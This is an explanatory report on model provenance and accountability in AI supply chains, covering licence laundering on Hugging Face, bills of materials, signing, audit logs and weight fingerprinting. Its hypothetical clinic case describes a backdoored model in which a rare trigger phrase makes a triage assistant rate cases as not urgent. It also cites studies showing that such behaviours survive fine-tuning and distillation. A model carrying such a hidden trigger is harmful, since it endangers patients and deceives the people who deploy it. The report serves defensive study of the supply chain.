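# Who can be held responsible for knowing what went into an AI model

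## What model provenance is and who is in the supply chain

Model provenance is the history of what went into an AI model: the data its developers trained it on, the earlier models they started from, and the changes other people made afterwards. A flaw in the data or a restriction in a licence can affect whoever ends up using the model, and they may learn of it only when something goes wrong.

Most AI products are built by more than one company. One trains a large general model and publishes it or sells access to it. Another adapts the model to a particular industry. The company whose brand is on the product may have done little more than write the interface. Each company can usually describe its own contribution, but none has an obvious reason to know what the others did, and lawmakers have only begun to decide whether any of them should have to know.

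These firms pass a model to one another as a file of weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it or train it further, and the file need not include any record of where the numbers came from. Some engineers use "model provenance" to mean only the line of earlier models from which the weights descend. That line, more plainly called weight lineage, is one part of a model's history.

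### How a model reaches its user

A developer collects text from the web, licenses collections from other firms and pays people to label examples, then trains a model from scratch on the mixture. The result is a base model, which others can adapt. The base developer is better placed to know what is in the training data than anyone else will be, though there is far too much data for a person to have read.

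Some of the text may come from a model. Developers ask existing models to write exercises, answers and critiques, and mix this synthetic data with human writing. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that such text is hard to trace because different systems can produce the same output. Distillation is a closer relationship, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the developer buys those outputs through an online service, the teacher's owner sees a customer sending a great many queries but may never learn why.

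A base developer can keep its model's weights private and sell the model's outputs, or it can publish the weights. A model is called open-weight if anyone may download its weights, though the developer usually doesn't publish the training data. People find these models on model hubs, sites such as Hugging Face where developers publish models and datasets.

From there the weights can change many times. Fine-tuning trains them further on a smaller, specialised dataset, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, often by averaging them, and needs no data. Compression shrinks the file, usually through quantisation, which stores each number with less precision. The Model Provenance Constitution, a 2026 reference document from the network equipment company Cisco, lists nine such ways to derive one model from another, including adapters,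 which are small add-on files that adjust a model without rewriting it. The maker can publish the result of any of these under a new name, and someone can merge or compress a model well without knowing anything about the text it was trained on.

The later steps may leave the weights unchanged. A host runs the model on its own machines and sells access, so it knows which file it has loaded, while its customers see only the answers. A vendor packages the model as a product, with an interface and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the end user does not normally see. Several firms may add such instructions in turn, and *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, reports that each firm sees only its own. The deployer, at the end of the chain, is the organisation that puts the system to use. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) gives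 the example of a hospital that buys a tool for reading lung X-rays, which contains a voice recognition model that the tool's developer got from another company. Brown points out that deployers often need information from further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report faults to whoever can fix them.

Firms can lose track of even their own changes to a model. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes businesses that download open models and rarely record how they alter them. Cisco, whose tracing tool the article announces, stands to gain from this claim.

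In the AI supply chain, parties nearer to the original data are called upstream and those nearer to the end user downstream. The idea of a chain is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network instead, because one firm often holds several positions and data from users flows back into upstream models.

### A clinic and its triage assistant

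In a hypothetical case, a clinic buys a triage assistant, a program that reads patients' messages and suggests how urgently each one needs care. The software vendor downloaded the underlying model, a medical fine-tune, from a model hub and runs it on its own servers. A small team made the fine-tune by training an open-weight base model on medical questions and answers the team had collected. The base model's developer had trained it partly on text written by another company's model.

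The assistant has three problems. The base model's licence forbids medical use, but the team's page on the hub names the base model without repeating the ban. Some of the dosage figures in the team's data are wrong, so the assistant sometimes gives bad advice about medicines. The fine-tune has also inherited a hidden behaviour from the base model. If a message contains a certain rare phrase, the assistant rates the case as not urgent, whatever the symptoms.

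A behaviour of this kind could realistically survive the team's extra training. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cisco and the model-testing firm VAIL, cites experiments in which planted behaviours survived fine-tuning, and another in which they passed from teacher to student through distillation. The experimenters had designed those behaviours to last, so the results show that nobody can assume further training has removed a model's flaws, but not that flaws usually persist.

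The evidence for each problem is in a different place. Anyone who knows the name of the base model can read its licence in a few minutes. The dosage data is on the team's computers, but a pharmacist without access to it would probably catch the errors by asking the assistant enough questions. There may be no record of the hidden behaviour anywhere, even at the base developer.

### Kinds of provenance fact

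If the clinic asks where its assistant comes from, it could get several true answers about different things. Chang and colleagues distinguish six categories of supply-chain information, which apply to the clinic's case as follows.

| Kind of fact | What it covers | In the clinic's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | The vendor's name is on the contract, the team's on the hub page |
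| Model-weight provenance | The parent models and every change to the weights | The fine-tune descends from the base developer's weights |
| Data provenance | The sources of the data and what people did to it | The team's medical data and the base developer's text collection |
| Model-mediated training influence | Other models that wrote data or labels, or scored answers | Another company's model wrote part of the base model's text |
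| Operational control | Who hosts the system, updates it or keeps technical authority over it | The vendor; neither the team nor the base developer can reach it |
| Behavioural characteristics | Resemblances that a tester can observe | The assistant may answer much as the base model does |

The paper's own case is Nemotron, a family of models that the American chip company NVIDIA publishes. Of 46 Nemotron models in one of the paper's two samples, 27 start from the weights of Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Nine start from Meta's Llama and ten from NVIDIA's own base models. NVIDIA documents all this, and it has also used Qwen models to generate synthetic training data. One Nemotron model descends from a Qwen model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had already modified. The name "NVIDIA" on such a model is correct and tells a buyer who released it, but the buyer would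 need the other categories to know what is inside. (Chang and colleagues went on to compare the models with fingerprinting software, to see whether the documented ancestry left detectable traces.)

Which category matters depends on the concern. Operational control matters if the concern is that a foreign company might read patients' messages or switch the assistant off. An open-weight model running on the vendor's own servers may not raise that problem, regardless of who published it. Someone worried about inherited flaws needs to know the model's weight lineage, its data and the influence of other models on it.

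What counts as lineage is open to dispute. Under Cisco's definition, two models are related only if a causal chain connects their weights. Distillation counts as such a link, but training on text that another model wrote does not, so the company whose model wrote text for the clinic's base model is not an ancestor. Cisco chose a narrow rule on purpose, and in doubtful cases it labels two models unrelated. It reasons that a false link can lead directly to an accusation of licence breach, while other reviews and audits will catch a link that the rule misses. That is a reasonable way to settle licence disputes, but in a safety inquiry a missed link does more harm than a false one, and a clinic has no forensic staff to find what the rule left out.

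### The accountability horizon

The parties in the clinic's chain could in principle pool what they know, but most of them have never heard of each other. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) named this limit the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which a given party cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn, but it may know nothing past that second step. The horizon is in a different place for each party and limits what they can see both up and down the chain. The clinic knows the vendor and might learn about the team if it asks, while the base developer does not know that the clinic exists.

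Cobbe and colleagues conclude that assessing a system's risks requires knowing how one party made it and how another is using it, and that often no single party knows enough about both. They add that record-keeping suffers, because a firm that does not know who may one day ask it for an account cannot tell which details to keep, or in what form.

Cobbe and colleagues mainly had in mind AI that firms rent as an online service. A vendor that downloads a model has the weights, so it can inspect and test them in ways a renter cannot. But it may have no agreement with the team that made the model beyond a licence, and the team may not know the vendor exists. Cobbe and colleagues consider "know your customer" checks, like those banks make, as a way for AI service providers to see further along the supply chain, though they expect such checks to reveal only a step or two. A team can't make these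 checks on anyone who downloads its model anonymously.

Cobbe and colleagues warn against assigning duties to the wrong party, though they propose no scheme for dividing them. Writing when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, they objected that it could make a firm several steps downstream answer for how someone else had trained the model. That firm could not comply and would be tempted to pretend it had, while the model's actual producer would have no obligations.

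Knowledge may also fail to pass along the supply chain for reasons other than distance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds that a supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial reasons, or may have created a risk without noticing, as the team did with its dosage figures. A risk may also arise only from the way several firms' components work together, in which case nobody can know about it until someone runs the finished system.

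In one well-documented case, in March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer found out within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic, where the model's identifier still contained the name Kimi. Cursor's previous model had blocked that kind of interception, so customers learned through an oversight what Cursor had known all along. A co-founder admitted that leaving Kimi out had been a mistake, and Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised arrangement with a host, Fireworks AI. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive put the base model's share of the total computing work at about a quarter. The base of the next version,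 Composer 2.5, is public, but deeplearning.ai's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

### Engineers who place responsibility elsewhere

A party that could learn more about what went into a model may not think that doing so is its job. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022; final version in *Big Data & Society*, 2023) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI systems, most lasting about an hour. Widder and Nafus found participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruiting services and introductions from earlier participants. The group came from four continents and included university researchers, contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies, which ranged from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. All but one identified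 as men.

The questions were about harm in general, but the answers also bear on provenance. Participants readily agreed that AI could do harm and mostly thought preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in the supply chain. One, who worked far upstream, compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to produce gun barrels: "I don’t know how I stop [harm], because I didn’t make the gun." An engineer in the middle of the chain, who built translation demonstrations from ready-made open-source parts, did not accept full responsibility for the underlying framework and thought final responsibility lay with the client who would deploy the service. Further down, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence customers was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, but uneasy that his product depended on a headset from Facebook,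 a supplier he did not trust.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that the builder of one need not understand the others. Modularity is a sensible way to write software, but they argue that it also trains engineers to treat everything outside their own part, including people, as out of scope. One student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machines had produced his images, so he could not judge the limits of his dataset. The team in the clinic's chain could easily know as little about how its dosage figures were produced. Documentation was also low-status work. One team had a contractor write its first model card, the short document meant to tell other people what a model is and what it can do.

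The exceptions tended to come from contact with the data or with users. A developer whose client wanted "object tracking" watched the training videos and saw garment workers working fifteen-hour shifts. She realised the system would log their breaks as idleness. Her team let the project lag until the client left. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who had looked at the footage.

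Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people, some of whom they already knew, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate ChatGPT and most of the present trade in fine-tuned models. They still give reason to doubt that a duty placed on "the company" will reach anybody with the time and authority to carry it out. Widder and Nafus discuss remedies such as having each firm add to a model card as the model changes hands, and having customers routinely question their suppliers about data and consent, as buyers of physical goods already do. The researchers also consider abandoning modular development for close work with the people a system will affect, which they concede is slower.

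### What "responsible" can mean

Someone who calls the vendor responsible for what is in the triage assistant may mean any of four duties, and these may fall on different parties.

A duty to find out requires a party to make inquiries, which lawyers call due diligence, before it relies on a supplier or customer. The vendor's due diligence would include reading the base model's licence and having a pharmacist test the assistant.

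A duty to record and pass on requires a party to write down what it received and what it did, and to give that record to the next firm. The record can be a bill of materials, a structured list of a product's components. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model's list could cover parent models, datasets, the models that generated synthetic data, licences, and anyone who can still update the system. In the clinic's chain, only the team can describe the dosage data accurately. It could do so with little effort, but the description helps only if someone downstream reads it.

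A duty to disclose publicly gives the facts to people who have no contract with the firm. Cursor already knew about Kimi but had not told its customers. The last duty is to pay for harm, and it can apply without the others, as when an insurer pays for accidents it knew nothing about.

Whether a party has broken one of these duties often depends on what the law counts as knowing. Actual knowledge means the party was aware of the fact. The vendor had actual knowledge of the ban on medical use if somebody there read it before the vendor sold the assistant. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a party as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. The vendor probably had constructive knowledge of the ban even if nobody there opened the licence, since the hub page names the base model.

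In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. A manager at the vendor who suspected a ban and told the engineers not to look up the licence would come close to wilful blindness.

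Under strict liability, a party pays for harm caused by its product or activity, whatever it knew. The appeal is clearest for the hidden behaviour, which no reasonable inquiry by the clinic would have found, and perhaps none by the vendor. If liability depended on constructive knowledge, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the difficulty of assigning blame among many contributors had already prompted arguments for strict liability for algorithmic systems. Reed and colleagues, who write about regulation rather than compensation, give the main reason for hesitating, which is that a rule placing the whole burden on one party makes it answer for things it neither knew about nor controlled. They would divide the burden according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control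 and ability to prevent the harm.

Constructive knowledge covers what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which depends on what suppliers recorded. If the team kept no list of its sources, the vendor could ask where the dosage figures came from, get no answer, and still have made every inquiry a court would call reasonable. Without a separate duty to keep records, a law that punishes firms only for what they could have discovered gives suppliers little reason to keep them, and may even make suppliers without records legally safer to buy from.

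## What publishers declare about their models on Hugging Face

A reasonable inquiry into an open-weight model depends first on the model's page on a hub, since an outsider often has nothing else to consult. The largest hub, Hugging Face, listed 2,942,466 public models when Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) copied its records for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. Publishers had created more than 1.1 million of those models in 2025.

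### The fields on a model page

The page displays the model card, and at the top of that file the publisher can add a header in a fixed format that software can read. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the hub's instructions to publishers, describes header fields for the licence, the training datasets and the base model (or several, if the publisher merged them). The hub uses the header to build the page and to let visitors search for, say, every model derived from a given parent. For the fine-tune in the clinic's chain, the header might read:

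```
license: apache-2.0
base_model: example-lab/general-8b
base_model_relation: finetune
```

The team picked Apache 2.0, a common licence that allows almost any use, from a drop-down list. The base model's own licence bans medical use, but the only trace of that licence is the base model's name. The team left out the datasets field. That field takes the name of a dataset on the hub, and the team never uploaded its medical questions and answers.

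All of this is the publisher's own account. If the publisher doesn't specify whether a model is a fine-tune, a merge or a compressed copy, the hub guesses, and some training software fills in fields at upload. But the publisher can edit the header at any time. Publishers can also skip the model card, which Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says is "not a requirement when publishing models".

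Some gaps in these declarations are oversights. In 2024 a Hugging Face employee with the username davanstrien noticed that a model's header didn't list its parent model and proposed the missing line in a post titled *Add base_model metadata*. The owner replied "Oh ok thank you!" and accepted the change.

A program can use a full header to trace a model's declared licences and sources. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, whose header lists Meta's Llama 3 licence, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the parent, and a training dataset. The program can look up each of those names, then the names on those pages. The researchers did this for 3,988 models, repeating the search until no new names appeared, and collected 708 datasets.

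Most headers contain much less. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers the header data of all 1,922,385 models on the hub in August 2025. Of these, 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named any training dataset. A model trained from scratch has no base model to name, but even a merged or compressed model's weights come from training on some data, so the missing datasets are harder to excuse.

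Publishers of popular models disclose more. Among the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, Erfan and colleagues found dataset information for 39.35% and a licence for 73.14%. A firm choosing a well-known model will therefore find this information missing less often than the figures for the whole hub suggest, though about three in five of these models still have no dataset information.

### Licences that exist only as labels

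The licence field usually names a standard document, which makes it look like the easiest field to rely on, but a publisher can name a licence without supplying its text. Jewitt and colleagues examined three common permissive licences, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD 3-Clause, which let anyone reuse a work, even commercially, as long as copies keep the licence text and the copyright notice. A publisher who selects "MIT" in the header but includes neither is doing what the researchers call permissive washing.

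To see how far the problem reaches, they assembled supply chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it, and an application that uses the model. They started from models that at least one user had "liked" and followed the base model field to add their ancestors. They kept only models that listed a dataset or had an ancestor that did. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, for Python programs containing a model's name, and analysed the code to confirm that each program loaded the model. After removing applications that no user had starred, they had 124,278 chains, containing 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

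In these chains, 96.5% of datasets and 93.4% of models had no licence file, compared with 39.8% of applications. A publisher can also paste a licence into the model card, so a missing file does not prove that the licence text is missing. The researchers therefore ran a licence-recognition program over both the licence files and the cards in the 28,724 chains where all three links had a permissive label.

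| Among items with a permissive label | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets (1,015) | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models (4,077) | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications (16,408) | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large companies did no better. Among the 15 verified organisations with the most followers, 7 of 462 items had both the licence text and the notice, and none of Google's 116 did. The program looked only at files with likely names. In a check on 1,089 repositories, this method missed every licence in 6.4% of them, far too few to explain the gap. The researchers think the gap comes from the design of the two sites. Developers on GitHub customarily put a licence file at the top of a project, while Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as a field in the header.

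The legal consequences of leaving out the licence text and copyright notice are uncertain. Jewitt and colleagues, who stress that they are not lawyers, argue that reuse without them may fall outside the licence, which would leave the work under ordinary copyright. A court might instead decide that a publisher who chose "MIT" from a list had given permission, and might have little sympathy if that publisher sued over a file it had itself left out. The risk to people who reuse the work seems greater where the publisher did not hold the rights.

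The researchers also checked whether applications preserve credit for models that their publishers fully documented. They found 2,104 links from such a model to an application, and the application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of them (5.75%). But an application can count as using a model if one line of its code downloads the model from the hub, and a developer who never redistributes the weights may not owe a notice. The figure is therefore better evidence of how little information reaches applications than of how many developers break a licence.

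### Restrictions that disappear on the way down

Permissive licences impose few conditions, whereas the base model in the clinic's chain has a licence that bans a use. The same five researchers studied restrictions of this kind in a second paper, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). They traced 232,270 chains, built in much the same way, and sorted licences by what they require. Share-alike licences, for example, require anyone who publishes an adapted version to keep the same terms. Licences written for machine learning, such as Meta's for Llama, limit what people may do with a model. The researchers then compared the labels at each link and called a lost or replaced label "license laundering", though they measured only the labels and not anyone's intentions.

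In one form of laundering, an item with no declared licence leads to one with a definite licence. Of all the chains, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model had one in 88.8% of cases. For example, ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models in the sample that list it as training data do. The top tenth of datasets with no declared licence account for 89.5% of these cases, so clearing up the rights to a few widely used collections would probably help more than advising thousands of small publishers.

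The 62.3% may be too high because the researchers counted the label "other" as no licence, and Hugging Face tells publishers with a custom licence to use that label. The clinic's base model, with its unusual ban, could easily be counted this way.

Licences are also replaced by ones of a different kind. Of the 87,639 chains in which every link had a recognised licence, 37.5% lost at least one kind of obligation along the way. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each more restrictive category survived less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for instance, were present at the start of 15,678 chains and remained at the end of 739. Part of this difference arises because developers tend to give their own work a permissive label whatever they started from, so a permissive dataset appears to have passed its terms on.

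Licence terms that limit use carried over from datasets to models in 55.8% of cases, but from models to applications in only 4.2%. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a licence with such terms, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it do not. Jewitt and colleagues note that these licences can prohibit medical decision-making. A clinic that checked only the application's licence would usually miss such a ban.

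A changed licence label is not always a breach. Courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, and an application's licence may cover only the developer's own code. Either way, the last label in the chain is a poor guide to the earlier ones, so the legal answer hardly matters to a firm trying to find out what it is using. The study also did not measure the step from a base model to its fine-tune, where the ban was dropped in the clinic's chain.

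Both studies have a selection bias, because they can follow only models that list their training data, themselves or through an ancestor, and they favour popular ones. The clinic's fine-tune would not appear in either unless the base developer had listed its own datasets. Jewitt and colleagues say the direction of the bias is unclear. Publishers who list their data may be more careful than others, and Erfan and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that 49.04% of models with both a dataset and a research paper on record also described their technical limitations, against 7.16% of models with neither. But that finding is about documentation in general, and nobody has measured whether restrictions are kept more or less often in the part of the hub where no chain can be traced.

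### Bills of materials

Model cards are mostly prose, and every publisher writes them differently. A bill of materials puts the same kind of facts into a fixed structure that a buyer's software can read. Software companies already use such lists so that users of a component can quickly find which products contain it when someone discovers a flaw.

Two bill-of-materials formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have extensions for AI. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026), the software security foundation OWASP released the first version of CycloneDX in 2018, and the format became the international standard ECMA-424 in June 2024. SPDX is an ISO standard. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors extended SPDX to cover datasets and the stages of training. They compared the result with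 regulations such as the EU's AI Act and with six industry use cases, interviewed practitioners, and tried it out in one company.

An entry for the clinic's fine-tune, with CycloneDX-style fields and invented details, could look like this:

| Field | What the team could enter | How the vendor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | triage-medqa 1.0 | Compare it with the hub page |
| Supplier | The team | Verify a signature, if there is one |
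| Ancestor | general-8b, second release | Test whether the two models are related |
| Licence | The base model's licence, with its ban on medical use | Read the base model's page |
| Datasets | 40,000 medical questions and answers; dosage figures copied from a web forum | Ask the team for the data |
| Technical limitations | Nobody with medical training has checked the dosage figures | Have a pharmacist question the assistant |

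A vendor that received this entry would learn of two of the chain's three problems before buying anything. The hidden behaviour has no row, because nobody who could fill it in knows about it. The entry also relies on the team's candour. A team that copied dosage figures from a forum without a second thought might well have written "curated medical data" instead. (Testing for a family relationship between models is possible, within limits that the next section describes.)

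Software usually compiles these bills from information on the hub. Erfan and colleagues ran OWASP's generator on their 97,940 models and scored the bills with the generator's own method, which awards up to 100 points for the fields it fills. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Every bill had the required structure, such as a serial number and a format version. Technical limitations appeared in 16.74% of the bills and a safety assessment in 9.76%. Nearly every bill had something in the description field, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful description instead of placeholder text.

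These scores depend partly on how well the generator works. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although Hugging Face asks publishers for one, so it probably fails to extract some of what the cards contain. The scoring also leaves out the parent model, so a bill could score well without stating where the weights came from. Erfan and colleagues advise users not to assume that a bill is complete just because it exists.

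The generator handles one model at a time. Both formats can describe a whole chain from dataset to application, but Jewitt, Li and colleagues report that no tool fills in such a record automatically. They want Hugging Face and GitHub to show upstream licences beside a model's or application's own and warn of conflicts. That would have helped the clinic's team, which may never have opened the base model's licence.

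*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) calls today's model cards "self-declared statements" and presents a training platform that acts as a neutral observer, so that the description no longer comes from the publisher. A developer uploads the data, the starting model and the settings, but cannot run their own code on the platform. The platform trains the model, records the inputs and outputs as it goes, and issues a signed bill of materials. Anyone can later check whether a dataset or model file is the one the platform handled.

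This is much better evidence than a model card, because a developer cannot train on one dataset and list another. But Vandendriessche and colleagues built only a proof of concept, which supports simple classification and regression tasks, not the training of a large language model. If the clinic's team had used such a platform, the bill would identify the exact file of medical questions but would not reveal that some of the dosages in it were wrong. The researchers also report that adoption of AI bills of materials remains limited, partly because keeping them up to date takes work and there are competing standards.

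### Signatures on model files

Cryptographic signing addresses the narrower worry that the file a user downloads may not be the one the publisher released. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a common signing format they developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

The signing program computes a hash of each file in the model. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a private key, a number known only to the publisher, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A user who downloads the model computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed list. If they match and the signature is valid, the files are the ones the key's owner signed. A publisher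 who does not want to look after a private key can use Sigstore, a free service that issues a temporary certificate to somebody who logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub.

A signature therefore shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. In the clinic's chain, the team's signature would protect the vendor from an impostor using the team's name, or from an intruder who had swapped the weights on the hub. It would be just as valid on a model with wrong dosages and a hidden trigger. The format does not yet have standard fields for training data, though Maruseac and colleagues plan to add them. Even then, the signature would prove only that the publisher made a statement about its data, not that the statement is true. It would still be useful in a dispute, because the publisher would find it hard to deny having made the statement.

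Signing spread quickly in ordinary software. Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), and the main repositories for Python and JavaScript code now use it. Signing has spread more slowly among AI models. Hugging Face has long displayed a badge on changes that a user signs with a personal key, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that few publishers signed their changes.

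The chip company NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment at Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the site automatically signed each model at upload under the uploader's identity. This spares publishers the effort, and is probably the only way to get small publishers' models signed.

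A model's signature helps only if somebody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, reports that producers sign models but that enforcing the check at download "remains manual". The clinic's vendor would therefore have to remember to check the signature.

Many users download and run a compressed copy that somebody else made, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the person who made the copy can sign it too, but a dishonest one could sign a tampered copy just as easily. The real test would be to repeat the compression from the original weights and see whether the result is identical.

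Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, and found usable files in 198. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression under the study's protocol. Nineteen listed the version of the compression software, but none recorded how the publisher had built it for its own computer, which can change how numbers are rounded.

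Some copies could still be checked, though. The researchers tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that documented their inputs unusually well. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. When they added two details that the cards omitted, a setting that controls rounding and a list of how strongly to compress each part of the model, seven of the eight came out identical on ordinary PC processors. The rounding setting can be held constant with almost no loss of model quality. All four repositories came from one publisher, so the success rate elsewhere may be lower.

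A match of this kind would show that whoever compressed the model had been honest. It would provide no evidence about the original, and a faithful compression would preserve the hidden behaviour in the clinic's base model.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A model card or a bill of materials describes a model at one moment, usually its release. After an accident, investigators need to know what changed, when, and who approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that each organisation keep a running log of changes and approvals, to which it can add entries but not remove them without leaving a trace.

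A common way to build such a log is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. The log's owner could still rewrite everything from that point on, unless an outsider has a recent hash to compare it with. Sigstore addresses this by recording signatures in a public log.

Ojewale and colleagues list what an organisation should record at each stage. A developer of a base model would log its data sources, their licences and its release decisions. A firm that adopts a base model would log the model's exact version, where it got the file, any limits in the licence, the intended field of use and the person responsible. Had the clinic's team done this, somebody would have had to write "medical" and the terms of the base model's licence in the same entry, and might have noticed the mistake. Later entries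 would cover the fine-tuning data, the tests, and each approval or exception, with reasons.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for a log with an invented case similar to the clinic's. A health system uses an assistant that drafts notes after patients' visits, and months later its safety office notices delayed follow-ups of abnormal test results. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the office must know which version was running during each visit, what instructions it had, and how often doctors accepted its drafts with little editing. In many organisations those facts are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues have published software that writes the log during ordinary development work, so staff don't have to assemble it afterwards.

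A log of this kind proves that an entry existed by a certain point and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry was accurate or that staff logged everything they did. It is strongest against a firm that alters its records after an accident, and weak against one that was careless from the beginning.

The proposal also depends on several organisations keeping logs that can be linked. Ojewale and colleagues suggest shared identifiers, so that the vendor's entry for the fine-tune could point to the team's entry for the same file without either party revealing confidential details. They accept that parts of the record will often be missing. The clinic's vendor can start a log on the day it downloads the fine-tune, but it cannot reconstruct what the team did before then.

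## What testing can show about a model's parents

The clinic's vendor cannot recreate records that the team never kept, but it has the model's weights on its own servers and can examine them freely. Requiring a firm to know what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed is fair only if some inquiry would have revealed it, so it matters what a firm can learn from the weights and at what cost.

The usual method is fingerprinting, which relies on measurements that change little when somebody fine-tunes or compresses a model but differ between separately trained models. Fingerprints work because training from scratch begins with random numbers, so two developers who use the same design will end up with different weights, whereas a fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually changes them very little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that compares weights by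 their cosine, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. One fine-tune of Llama 2 scored 0.9998 against its parent. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

### How Cisco's kit compares two models

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit can compare any two models whose weights are available or check one model against a database of fingerprints from about 150 base models.

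The first stage looks only at the architecture, meaning the model's design. A small configuration file describes this design, including the number of layers, their width, and how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model recognises. According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a close enough match at this stage counts as a "Confirmed Match", and the weights then don't affect the verdict. This is fast, but it seems inconsistent with Cisco's own definition of lineage, under which a shared architecture does not prove that two models are related. A new model trained from scratch with a copied configuration file could be reported as a relative. However, Cisco reports that the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from Open LLaMA, an independent reproduction of it.

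If the architecture is inconclusive, the kit compares the weights in five ways. Two of them use the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How close the embeddings of certain chosen tokens are to one another, a pattern that survives fine-tuning |
| Embedding norm distribution | How large the embeddings are, which reflects how often each token appeared in training |
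| Norm layer fingerprint | The values in the small layers that rescale numbers inside the model, which fine-tuning barely alters |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights of corresponding layers directly |

The kit's score is a weighted average of the signals it can compute from these. A score above 0.75 is a high-confidence match, and one between 0.65 and 0.75 is a weak match. The kit ignores the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because unrelated models often share one.

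These tests don't require special hardware. Cisco's kit runs on an ordinary processor, and modelDNA reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and finishes in about two minutes, so a vendor could hardly claim that testing is too expensive.

### How often the kit is wrong

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security reports that the kit classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly, that 98.1% of the matches it reported were correct (precision), and that it found 94.6% of the related pairs (recall).

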